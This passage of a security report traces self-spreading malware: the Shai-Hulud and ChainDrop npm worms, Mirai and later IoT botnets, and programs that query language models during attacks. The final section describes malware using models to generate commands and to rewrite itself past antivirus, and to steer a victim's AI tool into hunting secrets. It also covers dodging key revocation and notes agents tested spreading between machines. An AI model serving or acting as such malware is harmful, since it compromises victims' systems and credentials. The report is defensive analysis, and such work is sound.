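Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, which GitHub runs. A package is a piece of reusable code. Most packages depend on others, so installing one can install many more. npm has also long allowed a package to run a script during installation.

When someone installs an infected package, its script searches the machine for credentials. If it finds a token that allows publishing to npm, it downloads packages belonging to the token's owner, adds the worm to each and publishes them as new versions. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that this happens without the attacker doing anything. The machine is often a build server, which installs packages automatically each time a company assembles its software.

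The worm does not scan for machines. As in the "contagion" worm that Staniford and colleagues imagined in 2002, its victims make the connection themselves. They expected such a worm to spread slowly, but Shai-Hulud did not, and a variant of the growth model helps to explain why. Suppose that people install an infected version d times an hour, that a share q of those installations exposes a token able to publish, and that each token opens m clean packages. Then each infected package produces

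K = d q m

new infected packages an hour. With 2,000 installations an hour, one usable token per 10,000 installations and 20 packages per token, K is 4 per hour and the number of infected packages doubles about every ten minutes. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every package is equally popular, which exaggerates growth if the worm starts in popular ones. It does show how a worm can be fast when almost none of its victims hold anything useful to it.

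### The first wave, September 2025

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that the first package appeared to have been altered at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September. The worm used each stolen token to infect up to 20 packages, choosing the most popular. It had infected at least 187 packages by 16 September, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. By then, Eriksen had seen no new infections for about six hours, but he warned that the worm could lie dormant and that one accidental infection could restart its spread.

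Later totals differ. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), that puts the total at more than 500 packages on 23 September. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) puts it at more than 180 on the same day. Some lists may have counted every infected version and others each package once.

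GitHub stopped the wave at the registry, the central server that distributes npm packages. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Slammer could not have been stopped this way because its copies went straight from one machine to another. The upload filter worked because Shai-Hulud's copies were alike, and a program that rewrote its code for each package might have passed it.

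### The second wave, November 2025

A new version spread on 24 November. It could infect up to 100 packages per token and ran before installation finished instead of afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 packages and 1,092 infected versions. Datadog saw the last new infection at 18:00 UTC that day and thought npm had probably acted to stop the spread.

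The worm posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories (online folders for code), so researchers could track it. The security company Wiz saw about 1,000 new repositories every half hour, according to IT Pro. Datadog found more than 14,000, created through over 500 users' accounts, and Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives a higher total. These totals count repositories, not infected machines. If a copy of the worm found no GitHub token on its machine, it searched these repositories for one stolen from another victim and used that victim's account to post its data. Copies of the worm thus shared credentials by following a fixed rule, while copies of the agent that Guan and colleagues later tested did so by reasoning.

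Two companies published detailed accounts of how the worm reached them. One was Postman, which makes tools for software developers (Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*). At 05:00 UTC an automatic build installed an infected package because the project lacked a lockfile, which fixes the version of each package to use. The build had access to a token that could publish many of Postman's packages. For 17 of them, Postman had not turned on a setting that refuses tokens and requires a second login factor, such as a physical security key. Within 15 minutes the worm had published three infected versions of each of the 17.

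Staff received reports of odd releases three hours later and revoked the account's tokens within 27 minutes. By then the worm had long finished publishing. Revocation prevented further use of the tokens, but the infected packages stayed available. Postman could remove only 13 itself, and npm removed the other four at 15:56 UTC, almost 11 hours after their release. (Chehab's post also gives the exposure as about six hours, which does not fit its own timeline.)

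The worm infected none of the packages published by Trigger.dev, another software company. One of its engineers installed an infected package at about 20:27 UTC, more than two hours after Datadog saw the last new infected package appear. The engineer's machine held no npm publishing token, and the company already required a second factor to publish, so the worm could not spread from there. But it stole the engineer's GitHub credentials. Over the next 19 hours an attacker copied repositories 669 times and then overwrote 199 branches, or parallel versions, of the company's code. Staff removed the engineer's account from the company's GitHub organization four minutes after they noticed the attack, and it stopped at once.

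### Package worms in 2026

On 11 May 2026 a related worm entered npm through TanStack, a popular family of packages. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, attackers hijacked the project's release process, and the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. Other attackers could then release variants without writing a worm themselves.

The largest outbreak of the year was ChainDrop, on 4 August. It started with keyv, a package with about 150 million downloads a week, after someone took over its developer's GitHub account. The first infected release came out at 09:35 UTC. A timeline in Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) shows that a comment warning against publishing was posted from the same account 27 minutes earlier.

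By 10:28 the attacker had infected 11 packages from that developer's projects. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counts 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours. If only those 11 were infected at 10:28, the number of infected packages then doubled at least once every 35 minutes on average, compared with every 23 minutes for machines infected by Code Red. The comparison is loose because the worm can infect dozens of packages at once with one token. Researchers' totals varied here as well. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* gives hundreds of packages and more than 1,300 versions.

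| Outbreak | First infected package | Packages | Time covered by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, first wave | 14 September 2025 | at least 187 | about two days |
| Shai-Hulud, second wave | 24 November 2025 | 796 | less than a day |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444 | under four hours |

Smaller cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten infected versions of a single package on 28 August. In September, a worm payload that researchers had already documented reappeared in four releases after a gap of 111 days (Woollacott, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, 2026). Later that month, Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) described a worm that hit npm and PyPI, Python's equivalent collection, at the same time. By October, the commentator Rod Trent considered such worms routine (*Self-Propagating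 Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, 2026).

Each Shai-Hulud outbreak was short, but the family had lasted for more than a year. People supplied new versions of both Conficker and Shai-Hulud, but only Shai-Hulud needed new versions to survive, because the registry's operators ended each wave within hours or days.

### Revocation and patching

Revoking stolen credentials protects against this kind of worm much as patching protects against one that exploits a software flaw. Revocation can work faster, because revoking a token disables every stolen copy at once, while owners must install a patch on each machine. But one company can write a patch that fixes the same flaw everywhere, whereas each owner of stolen credentials has to find out what the worm took and revoke all of it. People also keep creating new credentials, so the pool of vulnerable hosts refills.

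Finding out what the worm took can be slow. Almost two days after the infection, Trigger.dev's engineer discovered that the laptop's trash folder contained a key to the company's GitHub app, which had access to customers' code. Some access also cannot be revoked. The company's cloud provider had no way to cancel open sessions, so staff had to write a rule to block them, about an hour after removing the GitHub account.

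If someone replaces a token on a machine that is still infected, the worm can steal the new one, so Microsoft advised ChainDrop's victims to replace credentials from a clean machine. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that some companies had published infected packages and also used them internally, so those packages could reinfect a rebuilt system. Infected USB drives caused the same problem for Conficker's victims.

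Some of the newer worms try to destroy data when someone revokes a stolen credential. Microsoft found that in certain conditions ChainDrop tries to install a program that watches a stolen token and destroys data if it is revoked. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports that revoking a key could also trigger the deletion of files in an October attack on Tensorlake's official package. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how one company told its engineers not to revoke anything or stop any process until it had scanned all their machines centrally. The scan flagged no machines. If one had been infected, waiting might have saved its files, but any stolen tokens would have kept working in the meantime.

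### How far a credential reaches

A stolen credential gives an attacker only the access its owner had. Trigger.dev's engineer could change the company's code but not publish its packages, and GitHub blocked the attacker's changes wherever the company had protected a project's main branch. Postman's token gave access to 17 packages at once. The worm got no customer data at Postman, which Chehab attributes to segmentation, since the build system had no route to that data. NotPetya spread so widely inside companies because a single administrator's password often worked on nearly every machine and there were few internal barriers.

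Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful. After the first wave, GitHub planned to cap the lifetime of npm publishing tokens at seven days, which is long compared with these outbreaks. According to ilert, attackers stole the token that led to the infection of PostHog, one of the second wave's first victims, on 18 November and published infected packages less than six days later.

GitHub also promoted "trusted publishing", in which a build server receives a temporary credential for each release, so nobody has to store one. This failed in the TanStack attack because, as Securonix explains, the credential is in the server's memory while the job runs, and any code in the same job can take it. Packages released this way can also carry a valid provenance record, a signed statement of where and how the build ran. All ten infected versions in the August case had an accurate record of a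 build that included the worm.

A second login factor is a stronger barrier, because a script cannot easily press a button on a security key. Nicholas Weaver, who had worked on containing scanning worms two decades earlier, told Krebs on Security that npm should require a person's explicit consent for every release, which would throttle such attacks before they could spread. Such a requirement brings q in the formula above close to zero. ChainDrop depends on exceptions. According to Datadog, it uses a stolen npm token only if the token can publish packages and skip the second factor. In May 2026 GitHub introduced a system that holds new releases until someone approves them with a second factor, but projects must opt in.

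Other changes reduce d. GitHub switched off installation scripts by default in version 12 of npm's software, and its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version. ChainDrop took much less than three days to infect 444 packages, so the delay could be very effective if someone spots an infected release in the meantime. Attackers have already got around the first change with the September worm that hit npm and PyPI, which ran when people ran the code and so did not need an installation script.

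### What reasoning could add

NotPetya and Shai-Hulud both got into fully patched machines without reasoning about their targets. A worm therefore does not have to be a deliberative agent to spread beyond unpatched hosts. A script can do it if credentials sit in predictable places and give access in predictable ways, as npm tokens do. ChainDrop's list of places to search on a Linux machine had 290 entries.

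The scripts had limits. Datadog found that one of ChainDrop's routines for logging in to a password store sent too little information and would probably fail. Another could not read the address of the server it needed. An agent might have read the error message and corrected the request. It might also have found passwords in chat messages or documents, or recognized what an unfamiliar key was for. To use the app key from Trigger.dev's trash folder, an attacker would have had to find out which customers had installed the app and request access to each one's code. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that the worm could do this.

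At Trigger.dev, the attacker went beyond the worm's known behaviour, looking around for 17 hours before destroying anything. The company suspects that a person took over once the worm had collected the credentials. An agent could do such work at many victims at once, while a human attacker has to pick a few. But the stolen access would have to last while the agent deliberated. ChainDrop could use a token within minutes of finding it, and an agent that took hours over each victim would more often find that the owner had already revoked it.

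## Mirai and its successors: devices that are cleaned and infected again

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory-set passwords that their owners had never changed. NotPetya and Shai-Hulud, by contrast, stole working credentials from the machines they infected. Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic. Restarting a device removed the worm but didn't change the password, so another infected device could soon find it and infect it again. Similar botnets were still spreading ten years later.

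### How Mirai spread

Devices infected with Mirai probed random IPv4 addresses for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, Mirai sent the device's address and password to a central server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, checked the device's processor and installed a matching copy of the worm. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes these steps from the worm's source code. If Mirai picked every pair equally often, a device that used one of the 62 had a 16 percent chance of infection each time Mirai reached it.

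The Mirai outbreak began at 04:37 UTC on 1 August 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues put the early doubling time at 75 minutes, about three times the 23 minutes implied by Code Red's fitted growth rate.

The number of infections did not double at a constant rate throughout that day. At 75 minutes per doubling, it would have grown from 11,000 to 64,500 in a little over three hours. A two-hour scan from a hosting company's address ended about 40 minutes before the outbreak, so the operators may have collected device addresses first and then infected those devices in one burst, with much slower growth afterwards.

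Mirai's devices were also weak. Most scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate, though this estimate is low because devices paused scanning to guess passwords and carry out attacks. The loader may have been another bottleneck.

### Counting the infected devices

The researchers used a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses and recognized Mirai by a shortcut in its code. Every probe carries a 32-bit number that is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was probing. Of the 370 billion packets the telescope recorded, about 86 packets would have matched by chance, but 116.2 billion did.

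Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses over seven months. Because a device's address can change, the researchers counted only the addresses scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, 600,000 at its peak in late November and about 100,000 at the end of February 2017.

The peak came from a larger pool of vulnerable devices. On 26 November a new variant began to exploit a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage home routers. The variant was faulty and knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to infect them, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The company soon patched its routers, and the number of Mirai infections fell again.

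### The reinfection cycle

Mirai deleted its own file once it was running, so like Code Red and Slammer it existed only in memory. It also shut down the login service it had used, which kept rival malware out. A restart therefore removed the worm but turned the login service back on with the same password, so the device stayed clean only until the password was guessed again.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, measured how long reinfection took. They infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, connected them to the internet and restarted them. Restarting removed the malware from all seven. The researchers then waited for the next infection, and ran the test three times on each device.

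| Device | Average time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 minutes 35 seconds |
| Network storage unit 1 | 14 minutes 35 seconds |
| Printer | 19 minutes |
| Network storage unit 3 | 37 minutes 47 seconds |
| Network storage unit 2 | 47 minutes 9 seconds |
| Camera | None within 48 hours |

The six devices that caught the worm again were reinfected after 21 minutes on average. If an owner restarted such a device once a day, it would still be infected more than 98 percent of the time. The camera was not reinfected because its login service refused all attempts for 30 minutes after each wrong password, and there were so many attempts that the worm rarely had a chance to guess the right one.

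### A trial with real customers

The same researchers found much less reinfection in people's homes. They worked with a European internet provider that randomly divided infected customers into three groups between November 2017 and April 2018. The provider quarantined one group, whose members could reach only a few dozen websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the second group and told the third nothing for two weeks.

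| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No message | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, but email made no measurable difference. Most devices became clean even when nobody had notified their owners, and restarts probably explain much of this. In the group that received no message, 37 percent of infections disappeared from the records within an hour. Among business customers, who are more likely to leave equipment on all the time, only 58 percent were clean after two weeks.

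Restarts cannot explain why the devices stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues saw only five of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier part of the study infected again over the next five months. Some owners had unplugged the device or changed its password, and some had reset their router, which can block connections from outside. But most devices in the group that received no message also stayed clean for at least three more weeks. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation, and they could not rule out that other malware that their records did not show had taken over some of the devices.

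The laboratory test applies to a device that is always reachable from the internet, but many household devices seem to be reachable only for a while. Mirai may therefore have depended on a smaller number of permanently exposed devices that were repeatedly cleaned and reinfected, and on new devices that people kept connecting.

### Why many devices are never patched

One company could write a patch for every machine vulnerable to Code Red or Conficker, but Mirai infected devices from dozens of manufacturers, and many of these devices had no automatic updates. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that often no one has a record of who owns a device or a way to warn the owner. An infected camera also keeps working, so its owner has little reason to look for a problem.

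Even a careful owner often cannot fix the software. Chip makers supply a basic set of programs with their chips, and device manufacturers add their own software. The manufacturer ships the result as a single signed file, so only the manufacturer can replace a faulty part, and manufacturers stop issuing updates for old products. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* gives the example of Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. In July 2026 more than 500,000 machines on the internet still reported running it, including over 82,000 cameras, though not all of them are necessarily open to attack.

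### Rivals for the same devices

On 30 September 2016 Mirai's author published its source code, and other criminals began to run their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers, with no equipment shared between groups. A device could run several of these programs at once, but botnet owners do not want to share its bandwidth, according to Trend Micro's *Worm War*. Mirai therefore stopped any rival program it found on a device. Its operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 known control-server addresses.

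This competition made each botnet less secure but did little to reduce the number of infected devices, because any device one botnet lost became available to the others.

Operators who changed their versions of Mirai more did not necessarily do better. One group added passwords rapidly but ranked 19th of the 33 by the number of times infected devices looked up its servers. The group with the most lookups showed no change in its code. The lookup counts come from a single American internet provider, so they indicate each group's size only roughly, but they give little support to the idea that a worm has to keep adapting to stay widespread.

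### Hajime and Mozi: botnets without a central server

Edwards and Profetis (2016) discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016. Like Mirai, it used factory passwords to log in to devices, but its copies updated each other directly. They joined the public network that BitTorrent users use to find files. Each day, every copy calculated a new search key from a file name and the date, then looked up which other copies held the file. The file listed the latest versions of Hajime's programs and carried the author's signature. Unlike Conficker, which also calculated its meeting points from the date, Hajime used no domain names that defenders could register.

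Researchers could also join the network. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), counted its members every 20 minutes from January to May 2018. For the first two months, the network had about 40,000 members at a time. The total hardly changed because about 2,000 copies left and 2,000 joined in each 20-minute period. At that rate, as many copies left in about seven hours as the network contained at once. The median copy lasted about five hours.

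Herwig and colleagues suspected that devices were restarting and being reinfected with Hajime, but they could not confirm this from outside. Home routers restart less often in rich countries than in poor ones, yet copies of Hajime in the United States did not last as long as those in India or Brazil.

Hajime grew when its author added new exploits. One for MikroTik routers, released on 24 March 2018, more than doubled the network to 93,000 devices in about a day and a half. Another used router flaws that researchers had made public ten days earlier, and the network reached its maximum of 95,746 within 31 hours. By the end of May it had fallen back to about 42,000.

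Mozi, another peer-to-peer botnet, infected hundreds of thousands of devices. In late 2023 someone sent out an update intended to shut it down, and many people considered it finished. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found that more than two years later, infected devices were still scanning and passing on the malware, although nobody was maintaining it.

### Whether these botnets need their operators

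Mirai may be less able to survive alone. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen studied 300 million attempted break-ins recorded by 7,500 decoy devices and concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep starting new infections. In the growth model, this means each infected device led to fewer than one other, on average, before it was clean again.

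The difference may be partly due to how the programs spread. A Mirai device finds targets, but the operators' loader infects them, so the botnet stops growing when its servers disappear. Mozi devices can infect new targets themselves.

In both cases the program did not need to reason about its targets. Mirai infected tens of thousands of devices in a day, and its descendants lasted for years, so fast spread does not have to end in rapid decline. Slammer's pool of vulnerable hosts shrank as owners patched their servers, but nobody repaired most of the devices that Mirai could infect. Mirai's early doubling time was longer than the 54 minutes that Palisade's agent took for each infection under ideal conditions, but Mirai had hundreds of thousands of nearly identical targets that it did not need to study. An agent could use the same devices only by controlling them from elsewhere, because a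 camera is far too weak to run a large language model.

### Android TV boxes

By 2025 the largest of these botnets had moved to cheap Android devices. *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing et al., 2025) reported 1.6 million infected televisions. On 24 October 2025 XLab, the group behind that report, received a sample of another program, which it named Kimwolf. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 1.8 million infected devices. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) lists TV boxes, set-top boxes and tablets among them.

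Kimwolf is related to Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai that researchers identified in 2024. Aisuru infects routers and video recorders, and its operators keep adding exploits for newly found flaws. SecurityWeek's *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices* links Aisuru to an attack that sent 29.7 trillion bits per second.

Kimwolf gets into devices through the Android Debug Bridge, a service that lets developers control an Android device from another machine. A home router normally hides this service from the internet. Kimwolf's operators got past the router through residential proxies, programs that let paying customers send their traffic through someone else's home connection. Once inside, they could attack other devices on the same home network. This gave them access to many devices that Mirai's random probes could not have reached, and a network telescope would not detect the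 attacks.

Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* gives a later total of more than two million devices and about 12 million addresses a week.

| Botnet | Infected devices | Date | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 600,000 | November 2016 | Cameras, video recorders, routers |
| Hajime | 95,746 | May 2018 | Routers |
| Vo1d | 1.6 million | February 2025 | Televisions |
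| Kimwolf | 1.8 million | Late 2025 | TV boxes |

The figures for Mirai and Hajime count devices active at about the same moment. The later figures may cover longer periods, so the real growth could be smaller than it appears in the table.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers that controlled the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against people who ran them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operation cut the operators off from the devices but did not repair them.

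Censys found that only 9 percent of Aisuru's reported control-server addresses remained active after the takedown. Within four months, however, the number of reported addresses was more than double what it had been before. Volunteers submit these reports, so some of the increase may come from volunteers looking more closely or making mistakes.

Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, according to the network company Nokia, which took part in the takedown. Nokia also saw the number of devices used in attacks each day rise from about one million to between eight and nine million. Censys, which reports these figures, also counted Android devices with the debugging service open to the internet. That count fell by just over 500 after the takedown and later returned to about the level of a year earlier. It is a poor measure of Kimwolf's pool of devices, because most of them are behind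 home routers, where an internet-wide scan cannot detect them.

### What has reduced the pool

Internet providers have had the clearest effect. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai infections fell by 98.5 percent at Telefónica Colombia, by 90 percent at the Vietnamese provider VNPT and by 80 percent at Claro. Antonakakis and colleagues think these companies probably took action, because the steep falls were concentrated in a few networks. A provider can block connections to the login service for all its customers at once, without finding each device.

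The trial with real customers showed that quarantine works too, and it may succeed where warnings from the national programmes against Conficker did not. But it costs a provider money and annoys customers. About half of the quarantined customers in the trial called the help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home could not work.

Several governments have acted against factory passwords. Since 2020 California has required manufacturers to give each device its own password or make the owner set one before first use, and the United Kingdom banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices in April 2024. US federal rules are weaker, because a 2020 law sets standards only for devices the government buys and a security label for consumer products is voluntary. All these measures apply to new products, so the number of vulnerable devices falls only as people replace their old ones.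 A ban on shared passwords also doesn't stop Kimwolf from infecting devices through the debugging service.

Replacing an infected device helps only if the new one is safer. Many Android TV boxes come with malware already installed, and the infected boxes form a botnet called Badbox 2.0. Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating they had broken into Badbox 2.0's control panel. If they had, they could have reached boxes that were infected before their owners first switched them on.

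## Malware that queries a language model while it runs

Mirai and the other worms described so far ran code that changed only when a person released a new version. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported LAMEHUG, a program that used a language model to generate the commands it ran on each victim's computer. By November researchers had described three more programs that query a model during an attack. Only one of the four tried to copy itself to other machines, and its model did not choose which ones. Most also depended on an account that a company could shut down.

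### The first four programs

Attackers emailed LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government bodies from hijacked accounts, posing as ministry officials. CERT-UA linked the malware with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to build a language model into its attack.

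The LAMEHUG malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent fixed requests to an open-weight model from Alibaba on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One request was for Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy the user's documents into one folder. LAMEHUG ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

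The security company ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as ransomware that used AI. PromptLock prompted a language model to write short scripts that would search a computer's files, copy data out and encrypt what was left. Researchers at New York University had built it as a proof of concept, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains, but ESET took it for an active threat. According to ESET, it used an open-weight model from OpenAI through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, so there was no provider account to close.

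Google found PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script, in early June 2025. It queries Gemini, Google's model, for new code that antivirus software will not detect, and one version requested a complete rewrite of itself every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, as Conficker did, though someone would presumably still have to open the copy. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's device or network.

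QUIETVAULT steals GitHub and npm tokens, as Shai-Hulud does, and posts them in a public GitHub repository. It then prompts any AI command-line tool already installed on the machine to look for more secrets. Google saw attackers use QUIETVAULT in real operations.

| Program | What it asked the model for | Where the model ran | Spread by itself | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | Commands to collect system details and documents | Hugging Face's servers | No known way | Yes |
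| PromptLock | Scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | Any machine running Ollama | No known way | No |
| PROMPTFLUX | New code to disguise itself | Google's servers | Tried to, through drives and shared folders | None known |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more secrets | Depended on the victim's AI tool | No known way | Yes |

### Little advantage over a script

LAMEHUG was not a deliberative agent. It sent the model the same requests from every victim's computer, and Google says it "blindly executed" the replies. It did not send the model the results of the commands, so the model could not correct one that failed.

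According to IBM's security researchers, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, this design lets attackers change tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, and may make the program harder to detect. The first claim does not fit LAMEHUG well, because its requests were written into the program. To ask the model for something different, the attackers would have had to send a new version or add a way to deliver new requests.

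The varying commands may not have helped the malware much either. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends looking for a chain of standard Windows tools that list system details, followed by many files being copied into one particular folder. The model might word the commands differently each time, but the request specified the folder and the information to collect, so the behaviour stayed much the same. A script of a few lines could have done this work without contacting an outside service.

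PROMPTFLUX had a more ambitious design, in which a language model would rewrite the malware's code, though viruses were already rewriting their own code without one in the 1990s. In one version, the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program with the model's code. A model can produce more varied rewrites than a fixed routine, but it can also introduce errors, and a copy with a serious error could not run or request a repair.

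Of the four, QUIETVAULT could benefit most from its model. A script like ChainDrop's searches a fixed list of places for passwords, but an AI tool can also read an unfamiliar file and recognize a key in it. Google does not say how many secrets QUIETVAULT found this way.

In February 2026 Google still saw no breakthrough in malware of this kind. *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of Beers with Talos, a podcast by Cisco's security researchers, argues that adding AI to malware is easier than finding out whether it works.

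### Programs that choose their next action

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini to write a small program that downloads and runs another piece of malware. HONESTCUE runs the returned code in memory without saving it to disk. Its prompts are fixed, like LAMEHUG's. Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing it.

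PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET discovered, involves the model in more decisions. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and a goal, and Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its position on the screen. ESET found that PROMPTSPY used this to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the goal is separate from the rest of the prompt, so the design could serve other purposes. A model has a clear advantage in this narrow task because menu layouts vary between phones, and a script with fixed positions would often tap in the wrong place.

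In September 2026, Cisco's researchers published an analysis of CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It can ask up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) what to do next, and it takes the action that gets the most votes. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) notes that the models choose from a limited set of actions. This makes the decision easier for them, but they cannot invent a method that the malware's developer left out.

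CLOSEDQUORUM needs no commands from a person once it is running. However, Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had used it on a victim. The public version contained placeholders instead of account keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system work. A month later, Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* that attackers were using another system with built-in AI to control infected machines.

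### Dependence on an account

A program that calls a remote model can stay small. CLOSEDQUORUM is 16.4 megabytes, much smaller than a large model's weights. It can run on an ordinary office computer and still use a model that needs expensive hardware. But such a program needs an internet connection and usually a key, a string of characters that identifies the account making the request.

If all copies use the same key, revoking it cuts them all off from the model at once, but leaves the program on the infected machines. The effect depends on what the malware uses the model for. LAMEHUG would have no commands to run, whereas PROMPTFLUX could keep copying itself in its latest form but could no longer change. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

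Some newer programs are designed to handle the loss of a key or a model service. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling it. CLOSEDQUORUM can continue if it loses one of its model services, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). All the providers it uses would have to act to stop it completely.

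Attackers have several ways to get access to language models without paying under their own names. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, lists criminal AI services, middlemen who accept cryptocurrency, free accounts, leaked keys and unprotected servers. It is unclear which of these LAMEHUG used. Google thinks the malware probably had stolen keys, but Fishbein cites a Splunk analysis that reported none in the program.

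Keys inside a program tend not to last. Fishbein found 647 of them in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and only three still worked, all from recent uploads. Fishbein suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them automatically. Many of the files were old, so some keys may have expired or been replaced, and most came from ordinary Android apps whose developers had been careless. But if Fishbein is right, the more machines a worm that carries its key infects, the sooner someone is likely to upload a copy and cause the key to be revoked.

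Usage limits would also slow a worm. One provider on Fishbein's list allows a free account 1,000 requests a day to a large model. If all copies of a worm shared such an account and needed two requests per infection, they could infect at most 500 machines a day, however many copies there were, so growth would stop being exponential at that rate. The agent that Guan and colleagues tested made hundreds of calls per target, so the same account would cover only a few targets a day. Attackers can open more accounts, but a worm that doubles every hour would need twice as many accounts every hour.

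QUIETVAULT avoids both problems by using the AI tool that the victim has already installed. A worm built this way would gain another account with each new victim, and there would be no shared key to revoke. It could infect only machines with such a tool, unless it needed the model for just part of its work. *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next* (Paganini, 2026) links to a report on CARBONATO, a botnet that steals credentials to fund its own access to language models.

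Fishbein considers unprotected servers the most durable source of model access. Many people who run a model on their own hardware leave it open to the internet by mistake, and earlier surveys had found more than 175,000 such machines running Ollama. These servers require no key, and their owners usually do not notice the extra use. However, their models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, and any one server can go offline without warning.

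### Detection through prompts and keys

A program that calls a model has to contain or fetch a prompt, the provider's address and often a key. Analysts who find the prompt can read in plain language what the author wanted, which is usually much easier than working it out from compiled code. Google's researchers read LAMEHUG's prompts and learned what the malware was meant to collect.

Defenders have begun to search for these traces on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Prompt Tagging + Searches, and new Curated Detection Rules* (December 2025) announced a way to tag and search for prompts in suspicious files. Cisco released CAIRN, a free toolkit, in September 2026. It searches existing records about a file for the addresses of AI providers, the first characters of their keys, prompts, and signs of software that runs models locally, without needing to download or run the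 file (Fetterman, *Introducing CAIRN*, 2026). The researchers used it to find CLOSEDQUORUM.

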